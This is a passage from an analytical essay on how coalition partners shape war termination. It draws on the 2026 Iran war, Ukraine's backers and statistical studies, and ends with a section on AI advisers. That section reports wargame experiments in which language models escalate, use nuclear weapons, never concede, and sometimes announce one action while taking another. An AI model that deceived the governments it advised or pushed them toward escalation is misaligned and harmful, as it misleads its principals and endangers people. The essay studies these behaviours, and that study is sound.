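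The immediate evidence for that forecast is mixed. When Iran confirmed Larijani's death, a senior Iranian official also disclosed that the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, had rejected offers to reduce tensions. Mojtaba reportedly wanted the United States and Israel to accept defeat and pay compensation first. Larijani might have softened that position later, but he died without having persuaded his government to negotiate.

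The killing seems to have mattered more for relations between the partners. IsraelInfo's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, traces their rift to it. By that account, the White House strongly objected to Israeli plans to kill two other Iranians, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, because it thought it could deal with them, and it warned Tehran through secret channels. The New York Times' *US officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026) says only that American officials believed Israel might have been planning to kill the two men.

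If the account of the warning is right, the United States was protecting enemy officials from its own partner. A partner that wants the war to continue can achieve a lot without its ally's help by killing negotiators, since the enemy then has fewer people who can make an agreement and get others to honour it.

### A truce between the United States and Iran

On 8 April the United States and Iran began a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan mediated. Israel was not a party to it, but Israel and Iran did not exchange fire again until June.

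Rettig Gur (2026), in *The War in Iran Is Not Over*, writes that the truce came just as Israel had prepared a major escalation against businesses owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, including in the energy sector. In his view, American and Israeli interests had overlapped almost entirely until that day. The quarrel over energy a month earlier suggests that they began to diverge sooner. Despite its plans, Israel stopped attacking Iran once the United States did, as Israeli officials had said it would.

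Talks in Islamabad failed within days. The United States blockaded Iranian ports and extended the ceasefire without an end date. Iran and Pakistan said the truce also covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed armed movement Hezbollah, but Israel and the United States denied this. Israel could therefore strain the truce without attacking Iran.

On 7 June Israel bombed Beirut, although Trump had publicly warned it not to. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel struck Iran in return. AP's *Who's calling the shots?* (2026) attributes the split to the two leaders' political needs. Both faced elections that year. Trump wanted to leave an unpopular war and bring down fuel prices, while Netanyahu had to stop Hezbollah's attacks and show that he was winning.

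AP (2026) reported that Israel and Iran backed away from further strikes within a day, though both said they were ready to retaliate. Iran announced on 18 June that it had finalised a framework agreement with the United States. In the running example, B gains from breaking a truce only if A is likely to rejoin the war. The June attack on Beirut did not bring the United States back into the war or prevent the agreement.

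The agreement soon ran into trouble. Bose, Ehab and Allen (2026) reported in *US-Iran peace talks in Geneva called off, clouding prospects for lasting truce* that Vice President JD Vance had dropped a trip to Geneva for talks on 19 June. The White House cited logistics. American and Iranian forces then attacked each other. Later that month the two governments agreed to stop the attacks, meet again and let ships pass safely through the strait, according to a US official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

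This understanding did not last either. Eichner's *Israel braces for renewed Iran fighting as Netanyahu, Katz cancel military ceremony* (2026) reports that by 8 July Trump was saying the ceasefire was effectively over. Israeli officials did not expect a full-scale war and saw economic pressure as the main lever against Iran. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse of the June agreement to conflicting positions on the Strait of Hormuz. That dispute was chiefly between Washington and Tehran, so Israel's wish to continue the war was not the main reason the agreement failed.

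### Blockade, elections and pressure for another round

The United States turned to a blockade. On 21 November its Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the blockade had lasted 130 consecutive days, according to JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026). Iran kept attacking ships in the strait.

Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) that the American and Iranian governments each thought time was on their side. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its frozen assets released and its oil sales restored before serious talks began. It would then reopen the strait, but would only promise to discuss its nuclear programme later. The United States wanted both sides to act at the same time, with nuclear commitments it could verify from the start. This is a commitment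 problem between enemies, and it would exist even if the United States had fought alone.

Other partners were urging restraint. The secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council said that more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones had hit its member states during the war. Gulf governments warned Trump that more bombing could lead Iran to retaliate against their infrastructure, and a Gulf source said everybody had urged him not to attack. These states could not veto a strike, but Trump held back partly because of what Iran might do to them.

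Israeli ministers said openly that Trump would decide. In July Netanyahu told ABC News that Trump led their coalition and denied having persuaded the United States to stay in the war, according to Israel National News' *'Nobody tells Trump what to do'* (2026). In November the defence minister, Israel Katz, called weakening the Iranian regime a "necessary objective" and its overthrow an "ultimate goal". But he said that both countries' armies were ready and waiting for Trump. Katz added that Israel would prefer to attack alongside the Americans, according to Berman's *Amid politicized debate in US and Israel*.

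Katz also claimed that Trump had planned a strike before Israel's October election and called it off himself, and that Netanyahu had told him the timing was bad. His account, in Israel National News' *Defense Minister reveals*, contradicts reports that Netanyahu had been pushing for an attack. Katz was answering critics who accused his government of seeking a war for political gain, so he had reason to attribute the plan to Washington.

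The election on 27 October left Netanyahu as caretaker prime minister while Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, tried to form a government. The Republicans lost the US Senate in November, and Vance blamed the war. Netanyahu meanwhile pressed for new strikes, arguing that Iran was developing chemical weapons.

Intelligence gives a weaker partner another kind of influence. If B persuades A that D will be more dangerous later, peace becomes less attractive to A, and B may not need to sabotage it. But A has to judge whether B is exaggerating. Iran denied the allegation. Israeli media reported that the army chief and researchers in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, saw no urgent need for a strike, although the Mossad's director was advocating one.

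Trump was not convinced that the threat was imminent. Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump to Axios* on 30 November that Trump had not given Netanyahu a green light and wanted Israel to have a new government first. One American official suspected that Netanyahu was trying either to draw Trump back into the war or to get his backing for Israel to attack alone. Renewed fighting would also have made it harder for Eisenkot to form a government.

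Netanyahu had asked his rival Eisenkot to join him in urging Trump to approve an immediate strike, but Eisenkot refused, according to Digi24's *Israel, între formarea unui nou guvern și riscul unui nou război*, which summarises a New York Times report. Trump's insistence on a settled government gave Eisenkot's refusal more weight.

A change of government in Israel may not end the disagreement. Eisenkot opposed an early strike, but after speaking to him Trump said that Eisenkot's attitude to Iran was very similar to Netanyahu's. On 3 December Trump said it "would certainly make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government, according to Republic World's *Resuming Israeli Strikes on Iran After New Govt Forms*. He had also said that he would not decide before the new year. People in contact with him told the New York Times journalist Jonathan Swan that on some days his choice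 seemed like a coin flip.

The war had not ended by then. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278* reported that the United States and Iran had suspended intensive operations but were still striking each other's assets and blockading shipping.

Like Rhee, Netanyahu could disrupt a truce he had not signed, but his ally could also reach terms without him, as Thieu's could. Israel is less dependent on the United States than South Korea or South Vietnam was, because it can strike Iran with its own air force. Still, Netanyahu sought American approval before striking again, and his rival Avigdor Liberman argued that the chemical threat did not justify acting without American participation.

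### Ukraine's backers

The governments that arm and finance Ukraine against Russia can change what Ukraine expects from fighting on, but they cannot order its army to stop. They also cannot continue the war if Ukraine stops, because they do not fight beside it.

Suppose B fights D alone for the whole stake of 100 and A only sends weapons. With the weapons, B has an even chance of winning, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Both have a war value of 40, so B's share in a settlement can be from 40 to 60. If A stops its deliveries and B's chance falls to 0.2, the range becomes 10 to 30.

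A has made B's terms worse, but the range of possible settlements is as wide as before. Cutting supplies would help end the war if B had been holding out because it overestimated its chances, but the cut could also encourage D to demand more. A also has less leverage if another backer steps in. If C sends enough to restore B's chance to 0.4, the range for B is 30 to 50.

The United States has acted as both backer and mediator. *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*, Главред's Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that US envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner resumed talks with Ukraine and Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, after an eight-month pause caused by the Iran war. American officials indicated they expected a deal by early January, when the Democrats would take control of Congress. European officials feared that a deal by then would require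 large Ukrainian concessions. Trump denied that he had set a deadline.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that he would turn to the new Congress if Trump had not persuaded Vladimir Putin to stop the war by the end of the year. If Zelensky expects more support from that Congress, he has a reason to hold out for better terms now, as a rising partner does. One European official thought that Putin was in no hurry either.

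Russia wanted Ukraine to hand over the Donbas, its eastern industrial region, and NATO to pull its forces back to where they stood in 1997. Ukraine could agree to give up land, but only NATO's members could move NATO's forces. Ukraine's NATO backers must therefore consent to any part of a settlement that they would have to carry out, even though they are not at war.

European governments chose five representatives for the talks. Russia objected to their presence because Europeans fund and arm Ukraine, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre en Ukraine : Kushner dénonce les « théories du complot »* (2026). The Europeans were ready to speak to Putin but wanted a ceasefire first. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov warned that by setting conditions they would "eliminate their own chances of dialogue", according to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before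 Christmas* (2026). Excluding the Europeans would make it easier for Russia to pressure Ukraine, but would leave Russia with promises about European security that European governments had not made.

By early December Washington was trying to include the Europeans in the negotiations on Ukraine. Kushner said on 1 December that American teams were working towards a position consistent with those of Ukraine and the Europeans, and that Russia wanted a lasting settlement. Rubio was more doubtful about Putin's intentions. At a NATO meeting in Brussels on 2 December, he said that the United States had told Moscow that Europeans must be represented in talks on Europe's security, as Gândul's *Europenii, chemați la Washington pentru negocierile privind Ucraina* reports.

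On 3 December the two envoys met the national security advisers of Britain, France and Germany in Washington. Both sides called the meeting productive, but Focus's *Продуктивная встреча* (2026) found no public decision on whether Europe would join the negotiations with Russia. Putin had again rejected a ceasefire, and Russian attacks killed five people in Kyiv that day.

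## What the statistics say about coalitions and the length of wars

Syngman Rhee delayed an armistice in 1953 and Napoleon III brought one forward in 1856, but neither case shows how partners usually affect the length of a conflict. To find out, political scientists have compared large numbers of crises and wars. They disagree even about whether partners lengthen or shorten conflicts, partly because they count different things.

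### Crises with and without a coalition

The clearest evidence that coalitions cause delay comes from crises. In *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, Chiba and Johnson (2019) studied 255 crises between 1946 and 2001. A crisis begins when leaders think that their country's basic values are threatened, that they have little time to respond and that fighting has become more likely. It ends when they think relations have returned to normal. Some of these crises included a war, and others ended without violence.

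Chiba and Johnson took their list of coalitions from Wolford, who defines a coalition as two or more states that jointly threaten force. A coalition took part in 54 of the crises. These lasted 241 days on average, compared with 120 days for the others.

They offer two reasons for the delay. Partners have to bargain with each other, and the enemy has to work out what several governments want and how they will combine their positions. When the Soviet Union demanded in 1958 that the Western powers demilitarise West Berlin, they needed several rounds of talks among themselves to agree on a reply.

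The simple comparison could mislead, because a coalition often forms after a crisis has begun. Only 14 of the 54 crises had a coalition throughout. Chiba and Johnson therefore split each crisis into phases and counted the coalition phase from the day the coalition formed. They compared crises within the same long-running conflict, such as the one between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and allowed for the balance of military strength and the involvement of international organisations. They estimate that a typical crisis lasts 128 days without a coalition and 384 with one.

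States might also seek partners mainly for disputes that are hard to settle. Those crises would last longer even without a coalition, so an analysis could wrongly attribute their length to the coalition. To account for this, Chiba and Johnson jointly estimated whether a coalition would form and how long the crisis would last. They used the number of neighbouring countries to help predict coalition formation, since nearby states can join more easily.

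Contrary to the usual suspicion, the unmeasured factors that made a coalition more likely were associated with shorter crises. This suggests that states prefer to join disputes that look manageable. Correcting for this raised the estimated effect of a coalition to 284 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 163 to 488.

However, the corrected model predicts that a typical crisis without a coalition would last only 12 days. The 201 crises that had no coalition lasted 120 days on average, and the simpler model gives 128 for the same typical case. The comparison is not exact, because the 12 days describe a crisis outside any long-running conflict, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the correction. The correction also assumes that neighbours affect the length of a crisis only by making a coalition more likely, but a country with many neighbours may have more complicated disputes even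 without a coalition. The finding that coalitions go with longer crises is therefore more secure than the figure of 284 days.

The effect was still large when Chiba and Johnson dropped the two crises that lasted more than 1,000 days, and then the two with 11 coalition members (the Gulf War and Kosovo). Adding a third member to a pair of partners lengthened a crisis by about 80 days. Coalitions built around a single major power did not end crises significantly faster than others. That is a little surprising, because a dominant partner should find it easier to decide for everyone, but Chiba and Johnson suggest that even minor partners may be important enough to be consulted.

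Part of the delay may come from logistics. Moving several countries' forces to a distant region takes months even if their governments agree on everything.

The 284 extra days are days of crisis, not war, and include time before the fighting starts and after it ends. In a crisis without fighting, partners only have to keep their forces ready while they argue about terms, whereas in a war they lose soldiers while they argue and have more reason to hurry. A stronger coalition can also end a war by conquering the enemy. The crisis results are therefore good evidence that partners slow down bargaining, but weak evidence that they prolong wars.

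### Counting the states in a war

Wolford found that coalitions have no overall effect on how long wars last. Older studies of war duration seldom examine coalitions directly. Most include the number of states in the war as one factor among many, so a war of two against two counts the same as a war of three against one.

Vuchinich and Teachman found no significant effect of that number in 1993. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, included it in a model with many more variables, reasoning that members of a large group may leave the fighting to each other. Long, in *Time Present and Time Past*, later re-estimated their model and added a measure of how hostile the main opponents had been before the war. Slantchev (2003), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, analysed a larger set of wars with fewer control variables. The table converts their estimates into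 percentages.

| Model | Wars | Effect of one more state on length | 95% range | Ten-state war compared with a two-state war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Stam, in Long's re-estimate | 73 | 16% shorter | 31% shorter to 1% longer | A quarter as long |
| The same, with past hostility added | 73 | 4% shorter | 23% shorter to 19% longer | 29% shorter |
| Slantchev | 104 | 15% longer | 0% to 32% longer | Three times as long |

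The first and last rows show opposite effects, and their ranges barely overlap. In the middle row, adding a single variable removes most of the effect, which shows how fragile such estimates are. Slantchev's figure comes from slides dated August 2003. His 2004 article covers the same number of wars, from 1816 to 1991.

The models control for different things, which may explain some of the conflict between their results. Bennett and Stam's model controls for each side's military strategy, while Slantchev's does not. According to Long, when several states fought on one side, Bennett and Stam's data describe only the dominant one. Their count of states may therefore partly reflect the strength of the smaller partners' armies, and a side with more soldiers than the data show could well win sooner.

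None of these models predicts individual wars closely. The wars in Slantchev's data lasted 14 months on average, and his predictions were off by an average of about 10 months. He compared this with an average error of 13 months for Bennett and Stam's model. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* later corrected errors in Bennett and Stam's reported accuracy figures, but still found that their model predicted significantly better than a naive one. With so much unexplained variation and only about a hundred wars, a moderate effect of coalitions could easily go undetected or appear with the wrong sign.

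### Long wars attract partners

Shirkey, in *Which Wars Spread*, notes that wars in which outsiders intervene are longer and deadlier than others, citing his own earlier work and Slantchev's. This could mean that new partners prolong a war, or that longer wars give outsiders more time to join.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Out of 100 wars, 50 last 3 months and 50 last 24 months. Outside states join half of the wars still going on after six months, but have no effect on when those wars end. The 25 wars that outside states join last 24 months, while the other 75 last 10 months on average.

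This bias is a real problem because most joiners arrive late. In the Correlates of War data that Shirkey uses, only 27 of the 99 interventions came in the first 30 days. A simple count of everyone who fought would keep the bias, but Chiba and Johnson's method of timing a coalition from the day it appears would largely remove it.

Shirkey also argues that long wars and interventions can share a cause. Distrust of the enemy can lead a state to pursue total victory. That aim takes a long time to achieve and threatens other countries, some of which join the war to protect themselves. The original belligerents also become more willing to offer territory in exchange for help, as Germany did with Hungary in the Second World War. Shirkey finds that outsiders are more likely to intervene in wars that follow a shift in the relative power of the main opponents. Joiners may prolong those wars further,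 for instance by insisting on the land they were promised, but the wars would probably have been long without them.

Intervention is also not exactly the same as coalition membership. A partner that fights from the first day is not an intervener, even if it later blocks peace. Britain and France count as interveners in the Suez war of 1956 because they joined after it began, but they were in effect partners from the start, since they had decided to join beforehand.

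### Talks during wars

In *Speaking with one voice*, Min instead asks when members of a coalition negotiate with the enemy. He argues that this depends on their relative contributions and recent battles, and tests the argument using daily data on each side in interstate wars over two centuries.

Min extends his comparison with hunters to explain why recent battles matter. Hunters who have closed in on a stag will probably keep going, while hunters the stag has repeatedly injured may look for rabbits instead. This agrees with Weisiger's finding that coalition members are more likely to leave after a run of bad battles.

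His measure of inequality equals 1 if one member contributes everything. If all members contribute equally, it equals 1 divided by the number of members, which is 0.5 for two partners and 0.1 for ten. The median for wartime coalitions is 0.66. Scores are hard to compare across coalitions of different sizes, because a coalition of two can never score below 0.5.

A member's contribution also doesn't necessarily show how much influence it has. The United Nations force in Korea scored only about 0.25 in late 1950, which makes its members look very equal, yet the United States had full operational control. Min got the same results when he left out Korea, when he left out states fighting alone, and when he measured battlefield momentum over 30 or 90 days.

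More talks do not necessarily mean a shorter war. In *Words of War*, Min reports that two-thirds of interstate conflicts in the past two centuries ended in a negotiated agreement, but he also shows that governments use talks to win political support or rebuild their forces. They are most likely to negotiate insincerely when outsiders are pressing them to talk and the fighting has no clear direction, and such talks may lead to more fighting. A data set that records only whether the parties were talking would not separate sincere peace offers from insincere ones, such as the Central Powers' offer of a general peace at Brest-Litovsk.

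### How opposite effects can cancel out

Partners could change how long wars last and still produce Wolford's null result for wars, because their effects can cancel out in the average. For example, ten wars might each last 12 months if a state fought alone. With a partner, four end after 6 months because the coalition overwhelms the enemy, and one ends after 6 months because one partner leaves and the other gives in. The remaining five last 18 months because a partner refuses terms that its ally would accept, so the average is still 12 months.

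Chiba and Johnson's results show two of these effects working in opposite directions. In their main model, a crisis is about 45% shorter when one side is completely dominant than when the two sides are equally strong. A partner that makes its side much stronger can therefore hasten a settlement, even though it also complicates the bargaining. In the crises they studied, the delay from more complicated bargaining was much larger than the time saved by added strength. The balance may well be different in wars, where strength decides battles.

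Coalitions can also change which disputes become wars. An enemy that gives in to a large coalition at once never appears in the data on wars. The remaining enemies expected the coalition to split or were willing to fight it anyway, and they may be unusually hard to defeat. Chiba and Johnson tested for a related problem, that some pairs of states are more likely than others to get into a crisis, and found that it did not affect their result. That test does not cover the later step from crisis to war.

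To separate the effects, researchers would need to know when each member joined, when it stopped fighting and how it stopped. They could then estimate the chance of each kind of ending, whether a general peace, a separate peace or a military victory. They would also need each member's strength over time, to compare a coalition with a single state of the same total strength. This would rule out weakness as the reason if the coalition took longer to win or settle.

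The hardest data to collect would be the terms each partner was willing to accept at each stage. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a war continued because a partner refused an offer or because the enemy never made a good one. Chiba and Johnson point out that even when partners began bargaining with each other is often unknown, because governments have reasons to hide such talks. For older wars, archives can supply the missing information, as they do for Emperor Karl's approach to France in 1917.

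Even with these data, it would be hard to separate cause from effect, because governments change their terms in response to the war itself. Changes caused by events outside the war are more informative. Stalin's death, for example, suddenly altered the communist side's negotiating position in Korea while the armies stayed where they were. If researchers compiled many cases of deaths in office and scheduled elections among coalition members, they could see whether peace tends to follow when a partner reluctant to settle changes its government.

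### Joint councils and joint commands

Partners can try to reduce such delays by setting up common institutions. Since 1816, coalitions have won more often when their members gave up more control to a central command. But members who fight well together can still disagree about what to demand.

In *How Friends Fight*, Mahoney (2023) treats military strategy as a bargain between partners over objectives, resources and who makes decisions. He compiled daily data on coalition command arrangements on each front in wars from 1900 to 2003. Joint command improved strategic performance where partners had roughly equal bargaining power, but worsened it elsewhere. Mahoney argues that joint institutions give partners credible information, which solves some of their bargaining problems and makes others worse.

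Shared information could also help partners agree on peace terms. In the running example, B refused an equal split after a failed offensive because it was still more hopeful than A. If a joint staff persuaded both partners that their chance of victory was 0.7, each would need at least 30 to accept peace, and they could equally split any total from 60 to 70. But a common estimate would not help if A expected its share to grow with time, because the partners would then disagree about how to divide the total, not about their chance of victory.

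The Supreme War Council is the best-known attempt to bring military and political decisions together. Britain, France and Italy created it in November 1917, after Italy's defeat at Caporetto, and the United States soon joined. The heads of government met there with permanent military advisers. McCrae describes how it became the Allies' main mechanism for running the war and planned their strategy across theatres for 1918 and 1919.

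The council was less useful for agreeing on a peace. When Germany asked for an armistice, the Allies had not agreed on the political basis for ending the war. The council approved the military conditions of the armistice at Versailles, but the leaders argued over the Fourteen Points mostly in smaller private meetings, where House's hint at a separate American peace influenced them more than any joint procedure did. Wolford (2018), in *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang*, traces the victors' later quarrels to America's entry into the war with a vision of world order very different from its partners'. Nearly a year of joint planning had not removed that difference.

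In the Second World War, the British and American chiefs of staff directed operations through a joint committee, but the Soviet Union had no seat on it. The three leaders discussed peace terms at their own conferences and put off many of the hardest questions. The Korean War is an even clearer example of how commanding an ally's army does not bring control over its government. Rhee had placed his forces under the UN Command in 1950, but in 1953 South Korean guards released the prisoners on his orders.

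Joint command has helped partners mainly with operations, but it may also affect peace indirectly by making it harder for them to leave the coalition. If the enemy is fighting on in the hope of splitting the coalition, joint command could shorten the war by removing that hope. But it could prolong the war if a weary partner's departure would have forced the others to settle.

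## Coalitions of states that rely on AI for advice, planning and negotiation

A joint staff gives coalition partners the same maps and reports. People have always had to interpret these, but AI systems now do some of that work. Governments could also use AI systems to estimate the odds of victory, plan operations and draft peace terms, while leaders still make the decisions. Most of the relevant research is on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

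There is no well-documented case of a coalition negotiating peace with the help of AI, so the effects on bargaining described here are inferences from the running example. Experiments show how language models behave in games, and official statements show what allies are willing to share, but neither shows how AI would affect coalition partners in a real war.

### What NATO's members share

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is NATO's first AI-enabled command and control system, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. In the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a senior official said allies needed to share data securely "while respecting national sovereignty".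 The defence publisher Janes reported that the American colonel in charge of the project said NATO owned the system and kept the data on its own servers.

NATO's 32 members still make their own rules for AI, and some build their own models. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, warned in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) that two allies might train models on different images and send a commander contradictory reports. The commander would have no agreed way to choose between them. Lynch wants common standards for training and documenting models, and for the level of confidence a model's output must reach before commanders use it. These standards would let allies compare their models without sharing them.

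These arrangements cover intelligence and operations, not peace terms. They could still affect a settlement, because what each partner expects to get from fighting on depends on its estimate of the coalition's chances of winning.

### Forecasts that agree and forecasts that conflict

An AI forecast that both partners trusted could help them agree on a division, as a joint staff's estimate could. But a shared model can also lead both partners into the same error. Suppose D in the running example puts the coalition's chance of victory at 0.6.

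| Forecasts | A's estimate | B's estimate | War value of A | War value of B | War value of D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 80 |
| Two models, with B's too hopeful | 0.6 | 0.85 | 25 | 37.5 | 30 | 92.5 |
| One model, too hopeful | 0.85 | 0.85 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 30 | 105 |

In the last row, the partners fully agree and no settlement is possible. In the middle row, they disagree, but a settlement is still possible if B gets more than half of what D gives up. With these numbers, a settlement is possible as long as the partners' average estimate is no more than 0.2 above D's. A shared forecast therefore widens the settlement range if it corrects overconfidence and narrows it if it spreads overconfidence.

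The 2026 war against Iran let researchers test AI models' forecasts of events that could not have been in their training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several models the news available at 11 moments early in the war and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check.

On the eve of the war, the models generally treated American strikes as likely, but they differed on whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher probability, citing reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower probability, on the grounds that the United States had sent too large a force to back down. All the models had the same articles. Two allies using different models could therefore disagree about whether a government is ready to settle, even if they share all their intelligence.

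Li and colleagues also found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political questions involving many actors. If that holds more widely, AI would help partners more with judging how long the enemy's fuel will last than with judging what terms a partner will accept.

Two governments that use the same model may still get different advice if they word their questions differently. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation almost to its original level. Partners who want a common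 forecast may therefore have to agree on the wording of the question as well as the model.

### Faster operations and faster drafting

Suppose D offers to give up 60 and the partners need two weeks to agree on a reply. If the fighting changes their chance of victory by only 0.05 in that time, the settlement range moves from 50–70 to either 45–65 or 55–75, and everyone can still accept 60. If AI planning lets the armies fight so much faster that the chance changes by 0.25, the range becomes either 25–45 or 75–95, and one side will reject 60.

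If AI speeds up fighting more than it speeds up consultation, an offer can go out of date before the partners are able to accept it, even though the range of acceptable settlements is as wide as before. A partner that dislikes an offer could also use the extra speed to attack before its allies have time to object. In March 2026, American officials complained about Israel's strikes on Iranian energy facilities after Israel had carried them out.

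Lynch said AI was reducing the time between collecting intelligence and giving commanders something they could act on. That suggests operations could speed up, but it doesn't show that they now move faster than allies can consult each other.

AI could also help negotiators search for terms. If a settlement covers ten issues with three possible outcomes each, there are 59,049 packages to consider. In the two-province example, peace was impossible until someone thought of adding money, or an island that B valued more than A did. A program that found such trades would widen the range of acceptable settlements, but only if governments told it what they really valued, and they have reason to exaggerate.

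*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that prepares all the negotiators separately and at the same time, then writes a report for a human mediator. Such private interviews might make governments more candid, but a government at war would need to be sure that nothing it told the system could reach its partners or the enemy.

A program that helps A and B find a general peace could also help their enemy, D, plan a wedge strategy by finding the separate offer most likely to tempt A. Faster search therefore favours a general peace only if A and B tell each other about D's offers or find a better package first.

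### Watching a partner

Stalin suspected in 1945 that his allies were bargaining with Germany in Bern, and he had no good way to check. AI could help a government sift travel records, payments and intercepted messages for signs that a partner was negotiating separately with the enemy. How much this helps depends on how suspicious the partners already are.

In the running example, A prefers to avoid peace talks if it thinks the chance that B will use them to leave is above about 28%. Suppose A has a system that warns it in 90% of cases when B plans to leave and in 10% of cases when B is loyal.

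| A's initial estimate that B plans to leave | After no warning | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 79% |

If A's initial suspicion is 30%, it would refuse talks without the monitoring system, but with it A agrees whenever there is no warning, which happens about two times in three. If A's initial suspicion is 5%, it would agree to talks without the system. With the system, it refuses one time in seven, and about two thirds of the warnings that make it refuse are false. Monitoring can therefore persuade a suspicious coalition to negotiate, but it can also lead a trusting one to refuse.

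Monitoring can also widen the settlement range by making promises between partners more credible, but only if B can punish A for breaking its word as well as detect it. Better monitoring would not have helped South Vietnam when Congress stopped American military action, because Nixon's promises to Thieu were not broken in secret.

The experimental evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players representing European powers negotiate, make alliances and capture territory. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of an earlier Diplomacy program to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether players had kept their promises. Its judgements of 50 messages agreed 84% of the time across three different settings. The model could read the messages and see the players'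 orders, whereas a government watching an ally would have only fragments of such information.

### When one partner has better AI

Lynch said that some NATO members, such as the United States, were already using AI to analyse imagery, while others had only begun to consider basic questions about it. If that gap gave one partner a much larger role in a war, that partner's claim on the spoils could grow within months. In the running example, a rising partner rejects any equal split now if it expects to take more than two thirds of the gains later.

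This narrows the range of workable settlements if the division of spoils follows military strength, the weaker partner cannot pay compensation in advance and the stronger partner expects its lead to grow. If the lead is about to disappear, the weaker partner is the one that prefers to wait. Suppose A could claim 60% of the gains today, but B will catch up and take half if the war goes on. A will accept peace if D gives up about 42, but B will hold out for 62.5. Peace is still possible, because D will give up as much as 70.

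A could lend its system to B so that both armies improve. That would slow the shift in shares, but B might come to depend on a system that A could withdraw, as Rhee depended on American ammunition. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that whoever sets common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their armed forces. It also credits some of Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026 to Delta, the country's own command and control system, so the richest partner does not necessarily have the best software. None of this shows that better AI has yet changed how allies divide spoils.

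### Language models in simulated crises

Early experiments looked mainly at whether models would start or escalate wars. WarAgent (2023) had language models play countries in historical conflicts, including the two world wars. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play eight nations for 14 simulated days, and several of the models tended to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeats that experiment, starting peace negotiations lowered a nation's escalation score by 2 and a nuclear attack raised it by 60. This score measures how violent the models were, but not whether they could agree on terms.

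In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with each model facing both of the others and a copy of itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different.

The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

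Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have discouraged concessions. Every game produced a winner, by knockout in 86% of cases and otherwise on the final balance, so a losing player had little to gain from conceding a little. A government that wants to end a war can often do better by conceding something. If its AI adviser never suggested this, the government might not look for terms within the settlement range, even though that range would be no narrower.

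Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But coalitions often negotiate under deadlines, such as elections and votes on funding, and an AI adviser that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might behave differently when a government needed an agreement by a set date.

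In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), fifteen language models played 54 two-player matches in which each player tried to destroy the other's base. Either player could offer a ceasefire or peace at any time. The models used these diplomatic channels often, but only one match ended in an agreed peace.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation for this result than a bias against peace in the models. A win earned 3 points, a loss earned none, and peace earned each player 1. With even odds and no mutual destruction, playing on was worth an average of 1.5 points to each player, so neither should have accepted peace. Peace was the better choice only for a player that put its chance of winning below a third. The game also differs from real wars, in which fighting destroys value, because peace usually cut the players' combined score from 3 points to 2.

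Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games, changing one condition at a time. When two LLM players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, 65% of the games ended in an attack. This share rose to 81.3% with a third player and to 100% when the players were told exactly when the game would end. It fell to 42.5% when they could send non-binding messages.

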